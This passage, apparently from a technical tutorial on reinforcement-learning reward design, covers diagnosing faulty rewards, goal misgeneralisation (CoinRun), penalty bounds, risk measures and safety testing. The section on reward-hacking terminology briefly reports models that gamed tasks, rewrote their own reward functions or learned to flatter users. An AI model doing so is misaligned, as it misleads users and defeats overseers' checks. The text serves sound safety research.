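Finally, the reward may have been adequate until circumstances changed. A penalty of 2 did no harm until the company moved staff into the empty corridor. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is to be expected, because designers check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind and agents later meet others, such as a new type of terrain. A vehicle whose dynamics change mid-run is a similar case.

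These causes can combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise badly from it.

### Comparing two trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Knox and colleagues recommend picking two trajectories, one of which people clearly prefer, and checking whether the reward function ranks them the same way. To diagnose bad behaviour, the designer can use the training reward to compare the return of the agent's trajectory with that of one people approve of, starting from the same situation.

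For the office robot, the quiet route scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the corridor scores 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. The robot takes the corridor, which scores higher although people like it less, so the reward is at fault. Any bump penalty above 3 reverses the order. With a penalty of 5, the corridor scores 2. If the robot still uses the corridor under that reward, it earns 2 points less per trip than it would on the quiet route, and the designer should look at training or generalisation. If two runs score the same but people rank them differently, this suggests that the reward lacks a component.

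When the agent's trajectory scores higher than the one people preferred, rescoring both under the original conditions shows whether the reward was wrong from the start. In an empty corridor, the fast route scores 7 and the quiet one 4, and the staff would also have preferred the fast route. The reward was therefore adequate until the corridor became crowded.

When the agent's trajectory scores lower, the designer next checks how the agent did in training. An agent that also scores poorly on its training tasks has probably not learned them well enough, and the designer can train it for longer or change the algorithm's settings without changing the reward. Dierkes and colleagues raised their simulated humanoid's median score by about half this way. An agent that did well in training and fails only in new situations has either learned the wrong goal or lost its competence.

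| Cause | Agent's score against the approved run | Next check | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Higher | The ranking is also wrong under the original conditions | New weights or targets, or a new component |
| Changed circumstances | Higher | The ranking was right under the original conditions | Updated weights or targets, or a new component |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Lower in new situations | The agent did well in training and now competently pursues something else | Training situations that separate the goals |
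| Unfinished training | Lower | The agent also does poorly in training | More training or better algorithm settings |

The comparison doesn't require a trained agent. Knox and colleagues applied it to published reward functions for driving, comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. In Knox's illustration, the car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for the crash, so crashing scores 3 and staying parked scores 0. Seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher.

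Researchers often leave out the figures that readers need to tell a wrong reward from other causes of bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight driving papers with shaped rewards, and only three reported the return of their trained policies. The other five relied on measures such as collisions. A reader of those five can't easily tell whether a car crashed because the reward favoured crashing or because training had failed.

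### Where the comparison fails

Sometimes no good trajectory is available for comparison. For example, nobody may know the best way for an unusual legged robot to walk. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the agent's own trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. The agent's trajectory can usually also be compared with doing nothing, as with the parked car. The agent must also be capable of the approved trajectory. If the quiet route includes stairs that the robot can't climb, we can't infer anything about the training from that route's higher score.

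The reward can still be wrong when the agent's trajectory scores lower than the desired one, because the comparison covers only those two trajectories. A half-trained agent in a boat race might score less than a boat that finishes the course cleanly, even though the same scoring would later lead the agent to circle in a lagoon. Comparing many pairs of trajectories reduces the risk of missing such a flaw, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) summarises these comparisons in one number.

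Comparing single trajectories also leaves out risk. Knox's reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing ranks the three outcomes correctly, but it favours driving over staying parked whenever the car crashes less than once in six drives. Knox and colleagues worked out the same break-even point for the nine driving rewards. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have scored higher than staying parked. All nine therefore failed this test, including the two that had correctly ranked the parked car above the crash.

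Discounting can also change which route scores higher. With a bump penalty of 5, the office robot's quiet route scores 4 and the corridor 2 when later rewards count in full. Suppose instead that γ is 0.8 per minute, the bump comes in the second minute and the robot earns its 10 in the last minute of the trip. The quiet route then scores −0.41 and the corridor −0.04, so the corridor is now better. A designer who ignores the discount factor would blame training when the robot takes the corridor, although the robot is maximising the return it was trained on.

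### The CoinRun experiments

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, the only source of reward. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

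Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted the results on 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins because they were in its way. The 41% of levels in which it got no coin include runs in which it died or got stuck, so not all of them are cases of a wrong goal.

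In the trajectory comparison, a run that collects the coin scores 1 and a run that passes it by scores 0, so the reward ranks them correctly. Making the coin worth 2 would not have helped, because during training an agent that simply ran to the right would have earned the larger reward too.

Koch and colleagues also investigated which goal the agent had learned. Their training method used two networks, a policy and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

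Koch and colleagues used a simple grid to test a formal measure meant to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how well a path is explained by agents heading for some goal and by "devices", which are fixed rules that turn an observation into an action. After the goal had moved, a path to its old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

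### A competent agent with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the definition the condition that the agent must be able to do the intended task in the new situation. The CoinRun agent meets this condition, since if it can reach the end wall, it could usually have reached the coin.

In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward. Another agent collected apples in a grid and could pick up shields for protection from attacking monsters. It trained on short episodes, in which monsters were usually still around, and went on collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. A language model whose prompt showed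 only algebra problems with two unknown values asked the user needless questions when a problem had none. It had learned the pattern from those examples, so this kind of failure doesn't require reinforcement learning.

Neither team said exactly how badly an agent must do to count. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the formal definition built on agents and devices requires low reward without defining "low".

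Whether an agent misbehaves because of a wrong goal or incompetence affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would normally help it in unfamiliar situations, but if it judges those results by the wrong goal, better predictions help it pursue that goal more effectively. Likewise, teaching the CoinRun agent to jump better would mostly get it to the end wall more often.

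### Training situations that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to add training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as this share increased, and even 2% helped a great deal.

Training may not correct a wrong goal if only a small share of levels separate it from the intended one, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may leave that agent unchanged. In three simple maze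 games, standard training produced the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find these rare levels automatically by measuring regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the top left corner has no regret if the cheese is there and high regret if it isn't. Training on high-regret levels therefore gives the agent more levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers proved that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret can't misgeneralise in this way on any mix of the available levels.

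The programs worked less well in practice than the theory predicted. The strongest one could edit levels and was given the exact best return for each. It prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When it estimated the best return from the agent's own attempts instead, it did worse than standard training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked. If the reward is wrong there, the method would train the agent towards the wrong goal more efficiently.

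If training never separates the goals, the outcome depends on which features the agent happens to pick up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They trained most of the agents on one object and then on another, and tested all of them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

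Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did. Koch and colleagues had seen the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. A designer therefore can't assume that either feature will dominate.

Brown and Young also found that goals learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. So if an agent keeps its old behaviour after its reward is revised and training continues, the new reward may be correct and the agent may still be pursuing a goal it learned under the old one. Scoring its trajectory under the new reward would help to show this, and training a fresh agent on that reward would show whether the earlier stage was responsible. The evidence comes from small networks in toy mazes, so it is unclear how strongly the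 effect applies to larger systems.

### Wider and narrower uses of "reward hacking"

Researchers don't agree on what to call these failures. *AI Finds A Way* treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also does, but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, along with a broad category called "objective misalignment". Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in a paper that also appeared under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

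Others distinguish between training and use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits learned during training and studies what it calls specification gaming after deployment. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, separates exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. The two often occur together, but a model trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter users without cheating on any stated task.

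Loose terminology makes evidence harder to combine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grouped two studies under reward hacking but warned that they measured related but distinct things. One examined reasoning models that gamed their tasks. In the other, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable environments occasionally went on to rewrite their own reward functions. Knox and colleagues object to the usual terms, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", because both seem to imply that the agent is at fault when it correctly optimises a flawed reward.

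"Misalignment" also has more than one meaning. In Knox's slides it describes a reward function whose ranking differs from people's, while other authors apply it to the agent. When choosing a repair, it is most useful to reserve "reward hacking" for cases in which the agent gains proxy reward, and to use "goal misalignment" for all four causes. By these definitions, the CoinRun agent is misaligned but not reward hacking, because it earns nothing when it runs past the coin. The office robot is reward hacking when the penalty for a bump is only 2, whether the corridor was always crowded or became crowded later.

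## How weights and targets steer behaviour

Once a designer knows that the reward is at fault, as with the office robot that bumped into people, they have to decide which weight or target to change and by how much. The effect of a change is rarely proportional to its size. A penalty can grow tenfold without changing what an agent does, and a small further increase can then switch the agent to a different policy.

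An example with invented numbers shows why. A delivery robot can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Deliveries a day | Crash probability a day |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0.001 |
| Medium | 14 | 0.005 |
| Fast | 18 | 0.04 |

The owner accepts a crash probability of at most 0.01 and wants as many deliveries as possible within that limit. Fast exceeds the limit, so Medium is the best choice. But the limit isn't part of the reward, so the designer has to find a reward under which Medium scores highest.

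### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose first that the robot's score is

deliveries − w × crash probability

The weight w is the number of deliveries that a crash with probability 1 cancels out. At w = 100, adding 0.01 to the crash probability lowers the robot's reward as much as losing one delivery.

| w | Slow | Medium | Fast | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 13.5 | 14.0 | Fast |
| 500 | 9.5 | 11.5 | −2.0 | Medium |
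| 2,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −62.0 | Slow |

Comparing two policies at a time shows where the winner changes. Switching from Medium to Fast gains 4 deliveries and adds 0.035 to the crash probability, a ratio of 4 / 0.035, or about 114 deliveries per crash. If w is below 114, the extra deliveries outweigh the extra risk, and Fast wins. Switching from Slow to Medium also gains 4 deliveries but adds only 0.004 to the crash probability, a ratio of 1,000 deliveries per crash. Medium therefore wins when w is between 114 and 1,000, and Slow wins when w is above 1,000.

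Raising w from 10 to 100 has no effect on behaviour, raising it from 100 to 120 cuts the crash probability to an eighth, and raising it further to 1,000 has no additional effect. A robot with many more policies to choose from would change its behaviour in smaller steps. Even so, a designer who raises a penalty and sees no response can't conclude that the penalty doesn't matter, because it may be below the next switching point.

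Some policies don't score highest at any weight. Suppose the robot could also make 14.5 deliveries a day with a crash probability of exactly 0.01. This would be slightly better for the owner than Medium and still within the limit. But Fast scores higher whenever w is below about 117, and Medium scores higher whenever w is above 100, so at least one of them scores higher at every weight.

### Targets as aspirations

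Now suppose the designer gives the robot a delivery target, g, and scores it by

−(deliveries − g)² − w × crash probability

The robot loses points for making either more or fewer deliveries than the target. The weight now converts crashes into squared deviations from the target, so its values aren't comparable with those in the first score.

With a target of 18, Fast loses nothing for its deliveries, Medium loses 4² = 16 and Slow loses 8² = 64. Medium beats Fast only if its lower crash probability saves more than 16 points, which requires w above 16 / 0.035, or about 457. Slow beats Medium when w is above 48 / 0.004 = 12,000.

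With a target of 14, Medium loses nothing for its deliveries, and the other two lose 16 each. Fast now misses the target and also crashes more often than Medium, so it can't win at any weight. Medium wins from w = 0 until w reaches 4,000.

| Target | Fast wins | Medium wins | Slow wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | Never | At every w |
| 14 | Never | w below 4,000 | w above 4,000 |
| 18 | w below 457 | w from 457 to 12,000 | w above 12,000 |
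| 30 | w below 3,200 | w from 3,200 to 36,000 | w above 36,000 |

Setting a target too high can therefore make safety depend on a carefully chosen weight. With a target of 14, the robot stays within the limit even without a crash penalty. With a target of 18, it is safe only if the penalty's weight is large enough. A weight of 500 is just enough at 18 but far too small at 30.

The required weight also depends on crash probabilities, which the designer may have estimated badly. Suppose Fast crashes with probability 0.02, still twice the limit, instead of 0.04. With a target of 18, the weight must then exceed 1,067 for Medium to beat Fast, so a designer who chose 500 gets Fast. A policy that breaks the limit by less needs a larger weight to rule out, because avoiding it saves fewer points. With a target of 14, the error makes no difference.

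With a modest target of 10, the robot chooses Slow at every weight and makes four fewer deliveries a day than it safely could. To set the target at 14, the designer must know roughly how much the robot can deliver safely, and that amount may change. Mustafa and colleagues warn that a car whose old target speed has become unsafe may stay within its limits but wander around without reaching any goal.

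A target can also lead the robot to choose a policy that it would not choose under any weight in the first score. With g = 14.5 and w below 50, it chooses the policy that makes 14.5 deliveries with a crash probability of 0.01.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to a reward function don't affect which policy is best. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number is one of them, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds in any environment. Doubling only the crash penalty can change the best policy, because it makes crashes count for more relative to the other terms in the reward.

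Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if all runs last equally long, because every return changes by the same amount. If the agent can end a run early, a positive constant favours longer runs and a negative one favours shorter runs.

A third harmless change lets a designer reward progress without creating a loophole. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to do this. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had run into such a loophole when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

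Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the problem on a short track. The bicycle loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for the last move into the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move, going forward earns 2 and going back loses 1. Each trip back and forth then gains 1, which is the same loophole as in Knox's progress reward on the grid.

The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′

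γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On Klassen's track, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. A forward move still earns a reward of 2, but a backward move now earns −4, because the bonus for moving forward is subtracted when the bicycle moves back. A trip back and forth earns a total of −2, as it did in the original problem.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run of T steps, the additions are

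γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on the policy. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

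In tasks that end, the final potential must also not depend on what the agent does, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential to 0 at every possible ending. Otherwise, a bicycle that crashed near the goal would keep a bonus that one crashing at the start wouldn't get. With this precaution, the designer can even revise the potentials during training, provided each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and adds the new state's potential as it is when the agent arrives.

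Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward may change the best policy in some environment. To use one safely, a designer needs to know more about the environment.

The crash weight and the delivery target can change the best policy, but the weight on a potential-based progress term can't, because multiplying a potential by 10 produces another potential. That weight can still change how quickly the agent finds the best policy. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly but were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping terms.

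### Penalties that are too small

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows how an agent can ignore a penalty in a problem with only four states. An unsafe state is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and reaching either state ends the run. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy goes straight there, since it loses 1 instead of 2. The goal is the better choice only if that penalty is above 2.

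If actions sometimes fail, the agent may need a longer and more expensive route to stay safe, so the penalty has to be larger. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose

penalty = (r_max − r_min) × D / C

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a step. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish from any state. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, from 1 when actions always work to 0 when they make no difference. In the four-state problem without randomness, the formula gives 2. They present it as the exact threshold, but in their own tests a smaller penalty was sometimes enough when actions were highly random. It is therefore better read as a cautious estimate. It also applies only to unsafe states that end the run and are all equally bad.

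An agent may pass the point of no return well before anything bad happens. A car that is going too fast near a pedestrian will hit them even if it brakes at once. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that actions have predictable results and that a violation follows within H steps of such a point. After a violation, the agent loses C at every step for ever (this C is a penalty, unrelated to the C above). To make safe actions always better, they require

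C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, C must be above 0.11 per step. With γ = 0.9, C must be above 1.87, because the agent gives less weight to a crash ten steps away.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, penalise the agent before the violation happens. They train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability p that an action will lead to an unsafe state, and subtract λp from the reward at each step. To keep the agent out of known unsafe states, they derive the lower bound

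λ > (1 − γᴴ)(r_max − r_min) / [ηγᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)]

H is the length of a run that ends in an unsafe state, η is the risk level above which a situation counts as unsafe, and T is the step at which the run crosses η.

The derivation compares the best unsafe run with the worst safe one. The unsafe run earns at most r_max at each of H steps and loses at least λη at every step from T onwards. A safe run of the same length earns at least r_min per step. The bound is the value of λ at which these two totals are equal, so with any larger λ, every safe run scores higher than every unsafe one.

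Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unsafe run lasts ten steps and its predicted risk passes η = 0.9 after nine. Without discounting, the run can earn up to 10 and loses at least 0.9λ in its last step, while a safe run might earn nothing. The penalty λ must therefore exceed 10 / 0.9, or about 11.1. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives 11.6. If η were 0.5 and the run crossed that level after five steps, the penalty would apply to five steps instead of one, and a λ of about 4.1 would be enough at the same γ.

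The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The predicted risk rises in a straight line along an unsafe run, which is how Zhang and Guo calculate T.
- Rewards have known upper and lower limits, and actions have predictable results.
- The agent has already encountered the unsafe states, or the designer has listed them.
- A safe run of the same length is available and incurs no penalty.

The last assumption is the easiest to violate in practice. If a classifier gives a safe action a risk of 0.2, the action's reward falls by 0.2λ, so raising λ increases the penalty for false alarms. The training program also differs from the proof because it stops a run when the next action's predicted risk exceeds the risk threshold, while the proof counts penalties that the agent receives after crossing that threshold.

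In tests on four simulated robots, Zhang and Guo raised λ whenever a new violation increased the bound. Their agents earned more reward with fewer violations than agents trained by two methods that didn't use a model of the environment, and did about as well as Thomas and colleagues' agents. The tests used three runs per robot and didn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of stopping risky runs early.

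### Penalties that are too large

A penalty far above all of these bounds can stop the robot from working at all. Suppose the delivery robot can also stay parked, with no deliveries and no crashes. Under the first score, parking earns 0 at every weight, while Slow earns 10 − 0.001w. Once w exceeds 10,000, parking scores best, even though Slow has only a tenth of the crash probability that the owner allows. With a delivery target of 18, parking loses 18² = 324 for the missed deliveries, so the robot keeps working until w reaches 260,000.

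The robot parks because every policy that delivers anything carries some risk. If it could deliver without risk, raising the penalty would never make parking better than delivering safely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) covers this case and proves that any sufficiently large penalty produces controllers that are both safe and as good as safety permits. A designer therefore needs to know whether the task can be done without violations before choosing a very large penalty.

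A large penalty can make the best policy harder to learn, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty C reduced violations during training but slowed gains in reward, because the agent explored more cautiously. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small grid with a patch of lava. They tried penalties from 0 to 5, and found that small ones led to unsafe policies while large ones made training take longer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a supervising program took over when a simulated running robot was about to do something unsafe, and the robot lost points for each intervention. Larger penalties made the trained robot safer but lowered its return.

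A heavy penalty at each step can also make it worthwhile to end the run early. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 per minute for useful work but loses q for every minute it spends close to people, and it is close to people throughout a 100-minute shift. A crash carries a penalty of 50 and ends the shift. If q is 1.2, working the whole shift gives a total reward of −20, which is better than the −50 from crashing immediately. If the designer raises q to 3 to protect people, working the whole shift gives −200, and the robot does best by crashing immediately.

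Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained an agent to balance a pendulum for up to 200 steps, ending the run early if the pendulum tilted too far. The original reward was never positive and became more negative as the pendulum tilted, moved faster or needed more force, so an agent could score higher by letting it fall early. For example, an agent that lost 0.05 per step for all 200 steps would score −10, while one that lost 1 per step and let the pendulum fall after five steps would score −5. To prevent this, Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the reward at every step, which changes those scores to 990 and 20.

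The constant bonus works for the pendulum because a longer run is always better. With the same bonus, a delivery robot whose run ended at its destination could earn more by driving around until time ran out. Thomas and colleagues' penalty avoids both problems because an agent that crashes keeps losing C at every later step and gains nothing by ending its run.

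## Comparing computed risk with the limits that were imposed

A penalty can be too small to change an agent's behaviour, or so large that the agent stops working. To check the penalty's weight, the designer trains the agent, estimates its risk and compares the estimate with the limit. The result depends on how the designer defines risk, and researchers have no agreed definition. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers and found that researchers defined risk to suit their own field, for example as a robot's collisions or a craft's failed landings.

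### Four measures of risk

Suppose a delivery robot should stay at least half a metre away from people. Its cost is 1 for every second it spends closer than that, so the cost of a run is the number of seconds it spends too close.

The probability of violation is the chance that the robot comes too close at least once in a run, so a run with one second of close contact counts the same as one with a whole minute.

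Expected cumulative cost is the average total cost of a run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a limit on this quantity as one of the most popular constraints in the field:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, γ is a discount factor for costs, and ξ is the threshold. The left side has the same form as expected return, so an algorithm that estimates future reward can estimate future cost in the same way.

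Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst runs. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, define it for a run's total cost C as

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, and the minimising u is the cost that separates those runs from the rest. Some papers write this as α = 0.1, so comparing two limits requires checking which convention each uses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a shop that wants to avoid running out of stock. Its average shortage can be low even if a rare surge in demand causes a very large one, and a limit on CVaR guards against that.

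Robustness measures by how much a single run meets or breaks a formally stated requirement. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of programs that score robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.1 metres gives a robustness of 0.15, and closing at 0.3 metres gives −0.05. When a requirement must hold throughout a run, the run's score is the lowest robustness at any moment. The designer still has to combine the scores of many runs into one figure, and *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) does this with measures that concentrate on the worst outcomes, as CVaR does.

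### How the measures disagree

Suppose the designer tests two policies in 100 runs each. Policy A keeps its distance from people in 96 runs but spends 30 seconds too close in each of the other four. Policy B keeps its distance in 80 runs and spends 2 seconds too close in each of the other 20.

| Measure | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a violation | 5% | 4% | 20% |
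| Average seconds too close | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of the worst ten runs | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Policy A meets the limit on the probability of violation but breaks the other two, while Policy B does the opposite. Averaging robustness would hide Policy A's problem. If the requirement is to spend at most 5 seconds too close in any run, Policy A has a robustness of 5 in 96 runs and −25 in four. The average is 3.8, which is positive even though four runs exceeded the limit by 25 seconds.

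The right measure depends on the harm. If a single close pass could injure someone, the designer should limit the probability of violation. If the harm builds up with exposure, total cost is more informative.

He and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross an arena with eight obstacles. The robot's cost was 1 for every step it spent within 0.5 metres of an obstacle. A method that limited average cost had the lowest average, 1.17 per run, but its robot collided in 4.0% of runs. The researchers' own method, which limited CVaR, had a higher average cost of 1.52 but a lower collision rate of 1.7%. Both collision rates had a standard deviation of about five percentage points across training runs, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is safer. Two other methods that limited CVaR had collision rates of 12% and 24%, so limiting a measure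 of the worst outcomes doesn't guarantee safety.

A limit on one measure can sometimes guarantee a limit on another. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps that probability below 1%. But keeping the probability below 1% doesn't guarantee that the expected number is below 0.01, as Policy A shows.

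*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that discounting weakens this guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 500 steps, its formula gives a guarantee of only about 30% for an intended limit of 1%. An unsafe last step adds less than a hundredth as much to the discounted cost as an unsafe first step, so a policy can satisfy the limit while being dangerous late in a run.

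Mestres and colleagues nevertheless used a discounted cost to train a humanoid robot and a drone, because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly. They then reported the share of episodes with a violation. A designer can likewise train on a convenient measure and then test the finished policy on the measure used to set the limit.

### Estimating risk from test runs

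The direct way to estimate the probability of a violation is to run the finished policy many times and count the violations. Three violations in 300 runs give an estimate of 1%. If there are no violations, the estimate is zero, but that doesn't mean the policy is perfectly safe.

Suppose each run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

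p ≈ 3/n

If n runs produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate, n clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the test plan allows one violation, the 1% limit takes about 475 runs.

The calculation assumes that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and tests one policy. Suppose a designer revises the reward ten times and tests each new policy for 300 runs. If all ten policies violate the constraint in 1% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no violations. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh runs. Wan and colleagues also point to statistical tests that stay valid when the tester decides during testing when to stop.

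Estimating CVaR takes more runs than estimating a mean, because CVaR averages only the worst outcomes. Out of 300 runs, it uses only 30 at α = 0.9 and three at α = 0.99.

A program can also learn to predict risk. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) trained a driving agent with separate networks to predict future reward and future penalties for violations. An inspector can therefore examine each action's predicted risk separately from its predicted reward. If a single network predicted reward minus penalties, a low score could mean either danger or slow progress. However, the risk prediction is calculated as if the car will always take the safest available action after the current one. The car's actual policy also takes reward into account, so the prediction can understate that policy's risk.

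Conformal prediction, which Wan and colleagues describe, uses a predictor's past errors to correct it. Suppose a program predicts robustness, and in 95% of held-out runs it overestimates by no more than 0.04 metres. A predicted robustness of 0.10 metres then becomes a lower bound of 0.06 metres. The bound holds in 95% of new cases only if they come from the same source as the held-out runs. Retraining with a revised reward changes how the policy behaves, so the designer has to measure the errors again.

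### Targeted tests and model checking

Random test runs can easily miss rare dangers. Suppose 1% of a robot's missions start close to an obstacle, and it crashes in 20% of those missions and 0.1% of the others. Its overall crash probability is about 0.3%, and two thirds of the crashes come from the unusual starts. Yet 300 random runs would include only about three such starts. A targeted test that begins every run close to the obstacle would soon reveal the high crash rate. To estimate the robot's overall risk, the tester then has to weight that 20% by how often such starts occur.

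*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding a failure gives the designer something to repair, but doesn't show whether the probability of failure exceeds a limit of 1%.

Model checking replaces counting with calculation. The tester divides the system's situations into a manageable number of states and estimates the probability of moving between them. Suppose a vehicle in open space next reaches its goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise comes near an obstacle. Near the obstacle, it crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to open space. If x is the chance that a vehicle in open space eventually crashes, then

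x = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9x)

which gives x ≈ 0.09. A model checker solves such equations for thousands of states at once. The answer is exact for the model, but the model may group situations that differ in important ways, and its probabilities usually come from test runs.

### The AMLAS-RL vehicle

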